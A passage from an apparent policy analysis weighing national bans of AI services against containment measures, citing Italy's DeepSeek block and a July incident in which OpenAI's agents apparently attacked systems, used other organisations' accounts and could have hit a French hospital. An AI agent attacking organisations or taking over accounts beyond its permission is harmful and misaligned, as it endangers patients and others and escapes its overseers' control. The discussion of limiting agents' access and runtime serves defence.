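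This duty to notify is limited. Article 35 sets no time limit and, unlike the health regulations on excess measures, does not require the state to give reasons. A government that blocked a single chatbot could probably rely on Article 34, which requires a notice only for stopped telegrams. The ITU's rules would permit almost any ban on an AI service, and other governments might learn of the ban from their own companies' complaints.

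### Whether a ban protects anyone

A ban works best when the danger comes through the service itself. Suppose criminals took control of an AI assistant that thousands of companies allow to read their email and run commands. Blocking it within an hour could prevent many thefts, even if the developer were slow to respond. The block would prevent fewer if users could still reach the assistant another way. DeepSeek's website still worked in Italy after its app disappeared from app stores, and users can often get around a national block with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in another country.

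A ban gives almost no protection against agents that attack from abroad. If France had blocked ChatGPT the week before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents could still have attacked a French hospital, because the hospital did not have to be an OpenAI customer. Blocking OpenAI's internet addresses would not have reliably stopped the agents either, because they also used other organisations' accounts and systems.

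A ban can also take tools away from defenders. During the July attack, a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM 5.2, helped contain OpenAI's agents, according to International Business Times' *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026). An order like the one against DeepSeek in October, which also covered other companies' tools, would have forced a government agency in Hugging Face's position to remove that model from its defences. One incident does not prove that Chinese models are indispensable, and an agency with time to prepare could find a substitute, but it might not have that time during an attack.

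The American banks took a more precise approach. They cut their own agents off from critical core systems, kept passwords out of the agents' reach, limited how long agents could run and planned how to keep working if they had to shut one down. These limits work whichever country the agent's developer is from, and they don't restrict other uses. Governments could require the same of hospitals and power companies, although a small hospital would need help to do what a large bank can do with its own staff. The limits would reduce the damage from an agent already inside an organization's systems, but they would not stop an attack from outside.
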